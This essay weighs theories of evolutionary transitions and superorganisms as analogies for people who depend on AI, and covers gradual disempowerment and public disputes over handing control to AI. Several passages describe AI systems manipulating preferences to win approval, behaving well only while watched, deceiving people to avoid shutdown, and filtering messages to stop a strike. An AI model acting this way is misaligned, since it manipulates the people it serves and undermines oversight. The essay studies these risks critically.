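For example, suppose a current pushes a ferry 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres to the right of its landing stage. A pilot who can steer left by any of these six distances can always cancel the drift. A pilot who can steer left by only 0 or 3 metres cannot. The best plan is to steer 0 metres against the three weakest currents and 3 metres against the three strongest, and the ferry still arrives 0, 1 or 2 metres off. No other pair of settings would bring the number of possible results below three. In general,

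N ≥ D / R

where D is the number of different disturbances, R is the number of different responses and N is the number of different results. The formula applies when, as with the ferry, different disturbances always lead to different results if the response stays the same. Here D / R is 6 / 2, or 3. To get the same result every time, the pilot needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

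Heylighen concludes that a superorganism should leave its members as free as possible to make decisions and encourage them to use different strategies. If a government had ten standard policies for a thousand different local problems, the same policy would produce at least a hundred different results, many of them probably bad. Millions of people who know their own circumstances can respond in far more ways. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the trail.

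### Freedom when AI supplies the variety

Ashby's law is a good argument against running a society by a few rigid rules, but a weaker one for human freedom, because the variety of responses it requires need not come from people. If the ferry gets an autopilot with all six settings, the pilot's judgement adds nothing. Similarly, if an AI system could respond to more situations than people can, a society could satisfy the law even if its human members only followed instructions.

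Human variety might still be valuable if AI systems were too similar. If a billion people took advice from three models trained on much the same text, they could all make the same mistake, and people who thought for themselves might notice it. But a society might need only a few such people, and developers could make AI systems more varied.

Variety also differs from freedom. An employer may need workers with many different skills and still give none of them a say in how the company is run. People value freedoms that may not help society respond to any disturbance, such as the freedom to change religion or spend a year doing nothing.

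Heylighen's own theory includes parts that have almost no freedom. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) suggests counting domesticated plants and animals among society's components because humans control their reproduction. Broiler chickens are therefore part of the superorganism. It has grown for decades without giving them any autonomy, since it uses them for meat and doesn't depend on their decisions.

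Later remarks by Heylighen also weaken the link between effectiveness and freedom. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), he describes stigmergy, in which one agent leaves a trace that prompts others to act. A termite drops a piece of mud, which attracts other termites to add more until they have built a mound. Wikipedia works similarly, because each edit invites others. Heylighen says such a system can be highly adaptive and coordinated "even though the agents themselves are stupid". If so, a superorganism could do some things well with members who had very little judgement. Writing an encyclopedia took more judgement than building a mound, but AI systems can now write too.

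Heylighen says solitary insects are no freer than insects in a colony, because simple rules govern both. This comparison leaves out reproduction, since a solitary bee can raise her own daughters, while honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs.

The trend he extrapolated has also changed since 2000. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, reported in 2025 that the level of democracy experienced by the average person worldwide had fallen back to where it was in 1985. By this measure, people have become more connected since 1985 without becoming freer.

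### When a ruler gains by looking after people

*Evolution's Arrow* (Stewart, 2000) starts from the problem of cheats. An ordinary member who spent resources on rewarding helpful members and punishing cheats would do worse than the rest of the group. Stewart's solution is a manager, a person or thing with enough power over the group to take resources from it and use them to make cooperation worthwhile for its members. The manager may gain this power by consent or by force.

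In Stewart's example, armed bands once lived by robbing farming villages. As more bands did this, there was less to steal, and a band could do better by taking over one village permanently. It then had a reason to keep other robbers away, build irrigation and settle disputes, because a richer village could pay more. The band farmed the villagers much as the villagers farmed their crops. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument in 1993 about roving and stationary bandits.

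A band gains more by staying than by robbing the village once if

T / (1 − p) > L

where T is what it can take each year, p is the chance each year that it will still be in control the next year, and L is what it could seize immediately. If it can take 25 sacks of grain a year or 100 at once, it should stay only if p is above 75%. With a 90% chance of keeping control, staying is worth 250 sacks on average. With a 50% chance it is worth only 50, and robbery pays better. A ruler who expects to lose power soon is therefore more dangerous to the village than a secure one.

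But security does not make a ruler generous. Suppose the village produces 100 sacks with no tax, and people work less as the tax rises, so that each percentage point of tax cuts production by one sack.

| Tax rate | Sacks produced | Ruler's share | Villagers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

A selfish ruler would choose a 50% tax. This is much better for the villagers than 80%, so the ruler's self-interest protects them from the worst treatment. But it leaves them with 25 sacks, when a lower tax would have left them with 64.

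An AI manager might also be able to replace people with machines, which Stewart's band could not do. If machines on the same land would earn it 40 sacks' worth a year, that would be more than it could collect from people even at the most profitable tax rate, so a selfish manager would gain by replacing them. Such a manager benefits from supporting people only while they produce more for it than anything else could, a condition that horses stopped meeting.

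Stewart recognises that rulers often exploit people. He argues that strong competition between kingdoms kept rulers' interests close to those of their subjects, because badly governed kingdoms fell. Without rivals, a ruler could overtax people for years. By this reasoning, a single AI system that managed the whole world would be especially worrying.

Competition between several AI managers might not help people much. It rewards whatever makes each manager's group more competitive, whether or not that is good for the group's members. Fierce competition between poultry companies, for example, has given them a reason to breed chickens that grow too fast for their legs. Competition would protect people better if they could switch managers, as workers can sometimes leave a bad employer.

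Mitochondria are one of Stewart's main examples of successful management. The cell controls how fast they release energy, and nuclear genes control how their DNA is copied. Once the bacteria that became mitochondria could not leave the cell, they could prosper only by helping it. Stewart writes that mitochondria have been "enslaved and lobotomised". A manager can therefore align its interests with those of its subjects by removing their ability to do anything but help it.

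Stewart's remedy is to control the managers. A collective can overthrow a bad ruler, but it then has to put its own leaders in charge, and they often behave like the old ruler because they have the same incentives. Stewart thinks democracy helps by letting voters remove a government, but does not go far enough. By the same reasoning, replacing one AI manager with another would achieve little unless people could also change what the new manager gained by exploiting them, and had enough power to enforce the change.

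### Turchin on integration and freedom

Turchin had personal experience of totalitarian rule. He helped found a Moscow group of Amnesty International in the 1970s, lost his job and left the Soviet Union in 1977. His *The Phenomenon of Science*, published in English that year, presents the integration of people as a continuation of evolution. Heylighen recalls in Heylighen and Wilson that the title echoes *The Phenomenon of Man* by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and that Turchin called the social superorganism a "super-being". His *The Inertia of Fear* (1981) criticises Soviet totalitarianism and defends individual freedom.

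These positions fit together because Turchin believed that human creativity drives evolution. In an entry for Principia Cybernetica Web, he, Joslyn and Heylighen argue that human thought brought a new mechanism of evolution, in which conscious effort replaces natural selection. New ideas now arise and compete in human minds, and the process is inseparable from acts of will. A state that crushes independent thought therefore blocks further evolution. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), Turchin and Joslyn foresaw direct connections between people's nervous systems, but insisted that integration preserve each person's creative core because that core drives evolution.

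This argument gives a reason to reject both the hive and the Soviet state. It treats people as valuable because they produce new ideas, not just because they have different responses ready, as in Heylighen's argument. But it has the same weakness if AI becomes more creative than people. AI systems already prove theorems that people could not, so people are no longer the only source of important new ideas. If creativity matters only because it drives evolution, people would lose their claim to freedom once machines drove evolution better.

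Turchin's opposition to the Soviet state could rest on the simpler conviction that it is wrong to crush people's minds, whether or not they contribute to evolution. That conviction would still hold if machines became more creative than people, and it would also apply to people who have no wish to create anything. However, it is a moral belief that the theory of metasystem transitions does not establish.

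### Predictions, recommendations and reservations

None of these theorists recommends that people simply submit to AI. They can seem more optimistic than they are, partly because readers mistake their descriptions of what might happen for advice.

| Source | What may happen | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey and Hochberg | Humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual | Steer the process and keep human agency |
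| Heylighen | Society becomes more integrated and its members freer | Let people develop in their own ways |
| Stewart | Cooperation spreads over larger and larger scales | Pursue it deliberately and control those who manage it |
| Turchin | People integrate into a super-being | Preserve creative freedom |

Stewart moves most openly from prediction to recommendation. In *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (2008), he argues that humanity should drive evolution intentionally and find its purpose in doing so. In *The Self-Organizing Society* (2017), he makes a more practical proposal for institutions that would align the interests of individuals, companies and governments with those of society as a whole.

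Rainey and Hochberg are less confident than their verdict suggests. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they think it is hard to predict whether a transition with AI would be adaptive, and they want people to study past transitions so that they can steer this one towards cooperation while keeping human agency. Wanting to keep human agency is hard to reconcile with the idea that losing autonomy might be fine, unless the result depends on how the change happens. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes their position this way, saying that the outcome depends less on technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship between humans and AI.

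The theorists are also unsure that anyone can shape the transition. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, they see this as the greater challenge, because people would have to settle how AI interacts with humans and who is responsible for what while the technology changes very quickly. It is unclear whether existing tools are good enough.

Rainey worries about tampering with inherited AI. A government or religious group could do this to bias people towards its goals, even if the AI had no aims of its own. He found it hard to see how the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence. The people in such a union would be subordinate to other people through AI.

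Rainey's tone has also become darker. He ended a draft of his later paper by describing future transitions as possibilities "shaped by human agency". In the version he published in 2026, he added a warning that humans could end up like mitochondria.

### From how life became complex to what would be good

Rainey and Hochberg claim only that a transition need not be undesirable. Someone who wanted to welcome it on the same grounds would have to argue something like this:

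1. When independent organisms became parts of larger ones, life became more complex and stable.
2. If humans became parts of a union with AI, life would become more complex and stable again.
3. Therefore, it would be good for humans to become parts of such a union.

The conclusion does not follow, even if the first two statements are true. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The missing premise here is that greater complexity and stability are good enough to outweigh what the parts lose.

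Complexity does not seem good in itself. The malaria parasite takes several forms as it moves between mosquitoes and people, so eradicating it would make life on Earth slightly less complex. Hardly anyone would count that as a reason to keep malaria. Stability is no better as a measure, since a cruel government can be very stable.

It is more plausible that complexity is good when it makes better lives possible. This would explain why the origin of animals was good even though bacteria lost their independence, since a bacterium cannot enjoy music or have a friend. But people already can, so a defender of the union would need to show that people would live better inside it than they otherwise could, or that the union itself would have a life worth living, and they could not show either from the history of microbes.

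Another possible argument for subordination is that people may have to accept it to survive. Stewart distinguishes evolutionary progress from human progress, and notes that members of earlier tribal societies were arguably happier than people in the nations that replaced them. He still asks whether people should adapt to the direction of evolution or risk becoming irrelevant to it. If groups that merged with AI would drive out all the others, merging might be the lesser evil. Even then, parents who want their grandchildren to think for themselves would not settle for the kind of survival that mitochondria have had for more than a billion years. People might also agree to limit the competition, which microbes could not do.

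Consent would be a stronger justification. If people understood what they were giving up, chose it freely and could change their minds, others would have much less reason to object. The argument would then no longer depend on evolution. But a completed transition is hard or impossible to reverse. The first generation could consent for itself, but its descendants would be born as parts and might have no way to leave.

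## What each comparison shows and hides about alignment

Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile workers all serve something larger or stronger than themselves, but the five questions have different answers for each. The last column of the table gives the likely answers for people if AI systems largely ran the world.

| Question | Mitochondria | Domesticated animals | Sterile workers | Humans under AI |
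|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reproduces? | They divide inside cells, but in most animals only those in eggs reach the next generation | The animals do, often with mates that people choose | The queen; workers destroy nearly all of one another's eggs | People do, unless someone restricts them |
| Who controls? | Mostly the nucleus | People | The whole colony, including other workers | AI systems, and perhaps the people who own them |
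| Who benefits? | The cell; nobody knows whether the ancestral bacterium gained | People; the animals gained numbers, but many have poor lives | The queen, and the workers' own genes through their relatives | Uncertain; it depends on what the AI systems do with their power |
| Can the subordinate leave? | No | Some can, such as dingoes; broiler chickens cannot | No; no lineage with permanent castes has returned to solitary life | Yes for now, but leaving gets harder as people lose skills |
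| Is it still needed? | Almost always | Only until something cheaper does its job | Yes, except where a species uses another's workers | Yes at the end of 2026, but perhaps not once robots can build and repair machines |

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act on the goals and values that people intend. Discussions of it often focus on a single AI system and the people who build it. The three precedents involve relationships that last for generations, and they suggest problems that could arise even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

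### Dependence with no way back

A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell because it no longer has the genes to live alone. For people who depend on AI, the danger is losing the ability to correct a mistake. Developers plan to retrain a faulty AI system or switch it off, but switching it off is practical only if people can manage without it.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's food deliveries, and a fault in it does $5 billion of harm a year. Its makers need ten years to fix the fault, so leaving it on until then costs $50 billion. While enough people can still plan deliveries by hand, switching it off costs $20 billion, so the government would do it. A generation later, nobody knows how to do the work, and switching the same system off would cost $300 billion. The fault is no worse and the off switch still works, but using it would now cost more than living with the fault. In *Instrumental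 succession*, Estep (2026) asks whether the people in charge of a real AI system would want to shut it down if it controlled critical infrastructure.

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar future at an event held by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said AI systems could become "so ingrained in society" that people would have to rely on them without understanding them, and society could then go off course even though nobody meant any harm. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A government that did not understand its own food supply might never notice that something had gone wrong with it.

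Mitochondria are a poor guide to how much such dependence would matter, because they have no welfare. Their history can therefore make permanent dependence look like a sensible division of labour. People would care a great deal about how they were treated by a system they could not leave. Unlike bacteria, they could also prepare to manage without it. For example, a government could pay some planners to organise deliveries without AI for a week each year, so that switching it off would cause little disruption.

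### Approval that the keeper has shaped

Breeders can produce hens that are content in an enclosure that would have frustrated their ancestors, so this contentment proves little about whether hens are better off. AI developers face the same problem in practice because they often train systems to give answers that people rate highly. This training works best if people's preferences stay fixed while the system learns to satisfy them.

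Suppose a town of 100 people uses an AI system that earns a point for each satisfied resident and has 200 units of resources. Giving one resident what they want takes 10 units, and persuading them to want what they already have takes 2. The system can satisfy 20 people by giving them what they want or all 100 by persuading them. Training that rewarded satisfaction would favour persuasion, and a survey of the town would find every resident satisfied.

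Better evidence must come from outside the system's influence. The town could ask people what they want before they start using the system and compare them later with people who never used it. The town could also tell residents how the system had tried to change their minds, then ask whether they still approved.

People may resist such influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects that as AI enters care and close relationships, some people will grow attached to it while others will show reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to their freedom. Reactance could protect people from clumsy persuasion, but a system that learned from experience might also learn to avoid provoking it.

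The comparison with domestication can also make the future look slower and safer than it would be. A breeder needs many generations to change what animals want, whereas an AI system might change what a person wants through a few weeks of conversation. Keepers can stop needing their animals, too, which someone thinking only of sheep might miss. American farmers stopped needing most of their horses within about four decades, and an employer could replace a worker with software in an afternoon.

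### Obedience under enforcement

Hardly any honeybee workers lay eggs while others police them, but many do once the policing stops. Obedience is therefore hard to interpret, whether people are obeying AI or AI is obeying people. Employees might follow an AI manager's instructions only because they would be fired for refusing. An AI system might follow its developers' rules only until it can tell that they have stopped checking. Good behaviour under supervision is thus weak evidence of good intentions, and developers need to know how a system behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

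In human societies, rulers need police officers and soldiers to enforce their orders. This has often protected people, because officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated enforcement could remove that protection. An AI system that monitored workers and cut off the pay of anyone who organised a protest would not need human cooperation.

The hive comparison is also misleading because kinship gives workers a reason to serve that people under AI would lack. People would keep all their reasons to resist, so a human society that looked as orderly as a hive would need more force or deception to stay that way.

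### Steering members through what they know

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a group can also control its members by controlling what they perceive. Ants choose where to look for food partly by following scent trails left by other ants, so changing the trails changes what thousands of ants do. This works much faster than natural selection, which needs a new generation to take effect.

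The paper, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, is mainly about how AI systems might learn from one another, but its argument about groups also applies to people. Intelligent members are useful to a group, but "simpler units are more easily controlled". A member that finds a new way to serve itself can damage the whole, as a cancer cell does. Members therefore tend to become simpler during a transition, as when specialised insect castes evolve smaller brains.

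An AI system could keep people from acting together without waiting for their brains to change. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, and 700 of them would strike if they expected at least 600 others to join. If they knew how many agreed with them, all 700 would strike. But the workers talk through an app managed by an AI system, which mostly shows them messages from the 300 who oppose a strike. Each worker concludes that only about 400 would join, so nobody strikes. The system could prevent the strike this way without forbidding anything or lying.

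Simplifying the members of a group also has a drawback. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a tightly unified group may produce fewer new ideas, because it has to keep its members under control. They think human culture has avoided this so far because people move freely between overlapping groups, and institutions use stories, reputation, punishment and pay to coordinate people who can still do many different things.

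AI could weaken both protections. If AI supplied the new ideas, a company or government would lose less by having passive members. Belonging to several groups protects people from manipulation partly because each group gives them different information. Belonging to several groups would help much less if people got their news, work instructions and friends' messages through the same few AI systems.

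### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
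3. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to others. For example, a rich company can influence laws, and the new laws can make it richer.
6. If this continues, people may become unable to affect what happens to them, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

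The unintended influence in the second step is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial example in rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. Such a government has less reason to keep its people educated, productive and content.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A year-long general strike would cost it $70 billion. If AI companies later pay $95 billion in tax and workers pay only $5 billion, the same strike would cost the government $5 billion. The voting laws may be unchanged, but people would have lost most of their power to make the government listen between elections, or to punish it for cancelling one.

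Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a government's new source of income. But Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so a government that used AI for all of those roles would be a harder test of its institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on healthy institutions to correct failing ones, because AI could weaken human influence over the economy, politics and culture at the same time. Voters trying to get a harmful industry regulated would have lost their economic power, their government would need taxes from that industry, and AI systems would have produced much of the news on which they based their votes.

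At the extreme, people are compared to "cattle in an industrial farm", with little part in the decisions that govern their lives. This is the same danger as in domestication, but nobody would have to intend it. It would be enough for companies and governments to keep choosing AI because it was cheaper or better at each job.

Aligning each AI system with its owner would therefore not solve the problem, because obedient systems could replace workers, soldiers and officials just as well as disobedient ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate, unintentional risk that involves many AI systems but no single decisive event. Carvalho (2025) raises a similar worry from economics in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Human-level AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, but it might also concentrate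 the world economy and break democratic institutions.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and AI-run security forces are expected to prevent a revolution. Jedlička thinks losses would also provoke resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and striking Hollywood screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Castro cites already shows signs of a wider reaction, with 57% of Americans opposed to building a data centre in their community.

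The same history also supports the original argument. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička acknowledges. The screenwriters had the bargaining power to win limits on the use of AI because studios still needed people to write scripts. A strike by workers whom AI could replace would achieve much less. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it.

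Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has traditionally protected workers, China's government keeps tight control of its companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. These differences would let people compare results and copy what worked. They would offer less protection if countries that kept people in charge fell behind the others economically or militarily, because those countries would face pressure to give up their rules.

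A warning can also change the future it describes. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval set off by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists. In the same way, fear of disempowerment could lead people to prevent it.

The online essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions the starting point, that civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing. If it doesn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. This is a reasonable objection to the first step, but it does little to weaken the rest, because a government that already serves its people badly could serve them even worse once it no longer needed them.

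A more hopeful objection is that AI could increase people's influence. If every citizen had a loyal AI adviser that read each proposed law and explained who would gain from it, voters might supervise their governments better. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend strengthening democratic processes, measuring AI's influence, limiting its role in important decisions, and studying how to align whole societies as well as single systems. But knowing that a law is harmful helps voters only if the government still has to respond to them.

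### Owners who act on an AI's behalf

Estep asks who carries out a gradual transfer of control. An older theory in AI safety, instrumental convergence, predicts that an AI system with almost any fixed goal would try to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these would help it achieve the goal. Estep argues that today's leading models have no fixed final goal, since they work on whatever their users ask for and each new user brings a different goal.

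On this account, companies do these things for the models instead. They guard the models against theft and attack, improve them from one version to the next, and buy the chips and electricity they run on. The companies then hand over parts of this work to the models. Estep compares this to a car that learns by copying its driver and does a little more of the driving each year, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

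His example is Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its software before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. This shows how fast people can hand over a task, but writing code is different from deciding what to build, and Anthropic's engineers still directed and reviewed most of the work. Their review would become a formality if the code grew too complex for them to judge.

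Estep proposes that people continue merging with AI, which he thinks would protect them from both extinction and irrelevance. He thinks the merger has already begun, because AI models learned from people's writing. But learning from someone is not the same as merging with them, and *Cognition spaces* describes even a closely linked person and AI as two distinct agents. The history of mitochondria is not encouraging either, since they lost nearly all of their independence by merging.

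He also suggests merging the major AI systems into one to end dangerous competition between them. If the merged system treated people badly, they would have no rival system to turn to. John Stewart's argument that rulers without competitors can safely exploit their subjects applies directly here.

### What evolution could not do

The cell nucleus evolved through natural selection, which kept genes that spread, whatever their effect on mitochondria. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI system to do things that would never help it spread, such as reporting its own mistakes or accepting shutdown. They could also build it to respect people who are no longer useful to it, whereas farmers have not reliably treated chickens this way.

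Anthropic publishes the principles it uses to train Claude in a document called a constitution. In part of the training, an AI model judges answers against these principles, and further training makes the better answers more likely. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight when its aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude may object to or refuse an instruction, but it should not lie or use sabotage to escape correction.

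The constitution also points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or an official might. This is an attempt to build into AI the protection that people lose when it replaces soldiers and officials.

Writing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. An AI system may end up with goals that its developers did not intend, and unlike a nucleus, it could plan ahead and hide what it was doing. Researchers have reported many cases of models deceiving people, often to avoid shutdown. Estep thinks that these models were imitating human behaviour they had learned from text and had no drive of their own to survive. That would affect how to fix them, but an AI system that successfully resisted shutdown would be just as dangerous if it had learned to do so by imitation.

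Even perfect compliance with an oversight rule would not prevent dependence. The food-delivery system in the earlier example could accept shutdown, and the government would still depend on it too much to shut it down.

People also have an advantage over every other subordinate in the table because they can see the change coming. Bacteria could not agree to keep their genes, but a parliament can require hospitals to keep staff who can work without AI, reserve certain decisions for elected officials or ban a dangerous kind of system. These measures need support while people still have enough power to enforce them.

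None of the three precedents covers the possibility that AI escapes human control and kills everyone. A cell that destroyed its mitochondria would normally die, and a farmer who killed every sheep would have no wool, so the stronger party usually has a reason to keep the weaker one alive. Estep argues that a single AI without rivals would have little reason to destroy people unless it saw them as a threat or used so many resources that Earth became uninhabitable. Those exceptions are large, and people who could build a competing AI might well look like a threat.

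Extinction and subordination require different precautions. Keeping people economically useful would help prevent gradual disempowerment but would do little to stop a hostile system that could already build its own robots. AI that always obeyed its owner would not take over by itself, but the owner could still use it to make everyone else powerless. The two dangers overlap only at the last step of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people have so little influence that they can no longer secure food.

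### The argument over a handover

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, where it is hard to justify keeping a human at the wheel once a machine clearly saves more lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but would also want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

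Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover, and Altman called it a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his prediction that people would become "like pet Labradors", which Marvin Minsky had described in 1970 as the lucky outcome.

Amodei replied on the day the report appeared that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story. Williams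 (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer Amodei's support for a handover from his own writing and from what other Anthropic leaders have said.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but an AI that completes enough tasks can end up governing. A benefits office might use AI to summarise applications, then to rank them, then to recommend a decision on each. Even if the law still required an official to approve every decision, an official with 400 to approve in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each and would see only the facts the AI had chosen. In practice, the AI would decide most cases, though nobody had voted to let it.

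Some people do favour a deliberate handover, in which humans would survive in comfort while AI directs the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, separates this view from successionism, which welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. That condition would be very hard to meet, because the AI might have faked the behaviour and shaped the approval that people would have to judge it by. Teslo also asks at what point most of humanity would have consented.

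Others in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this a "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) examines how people could keep control of their institutions instead. Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can help cause the failure. Developers who are sure people will lose control have little reason to spend money on ways to keep it.
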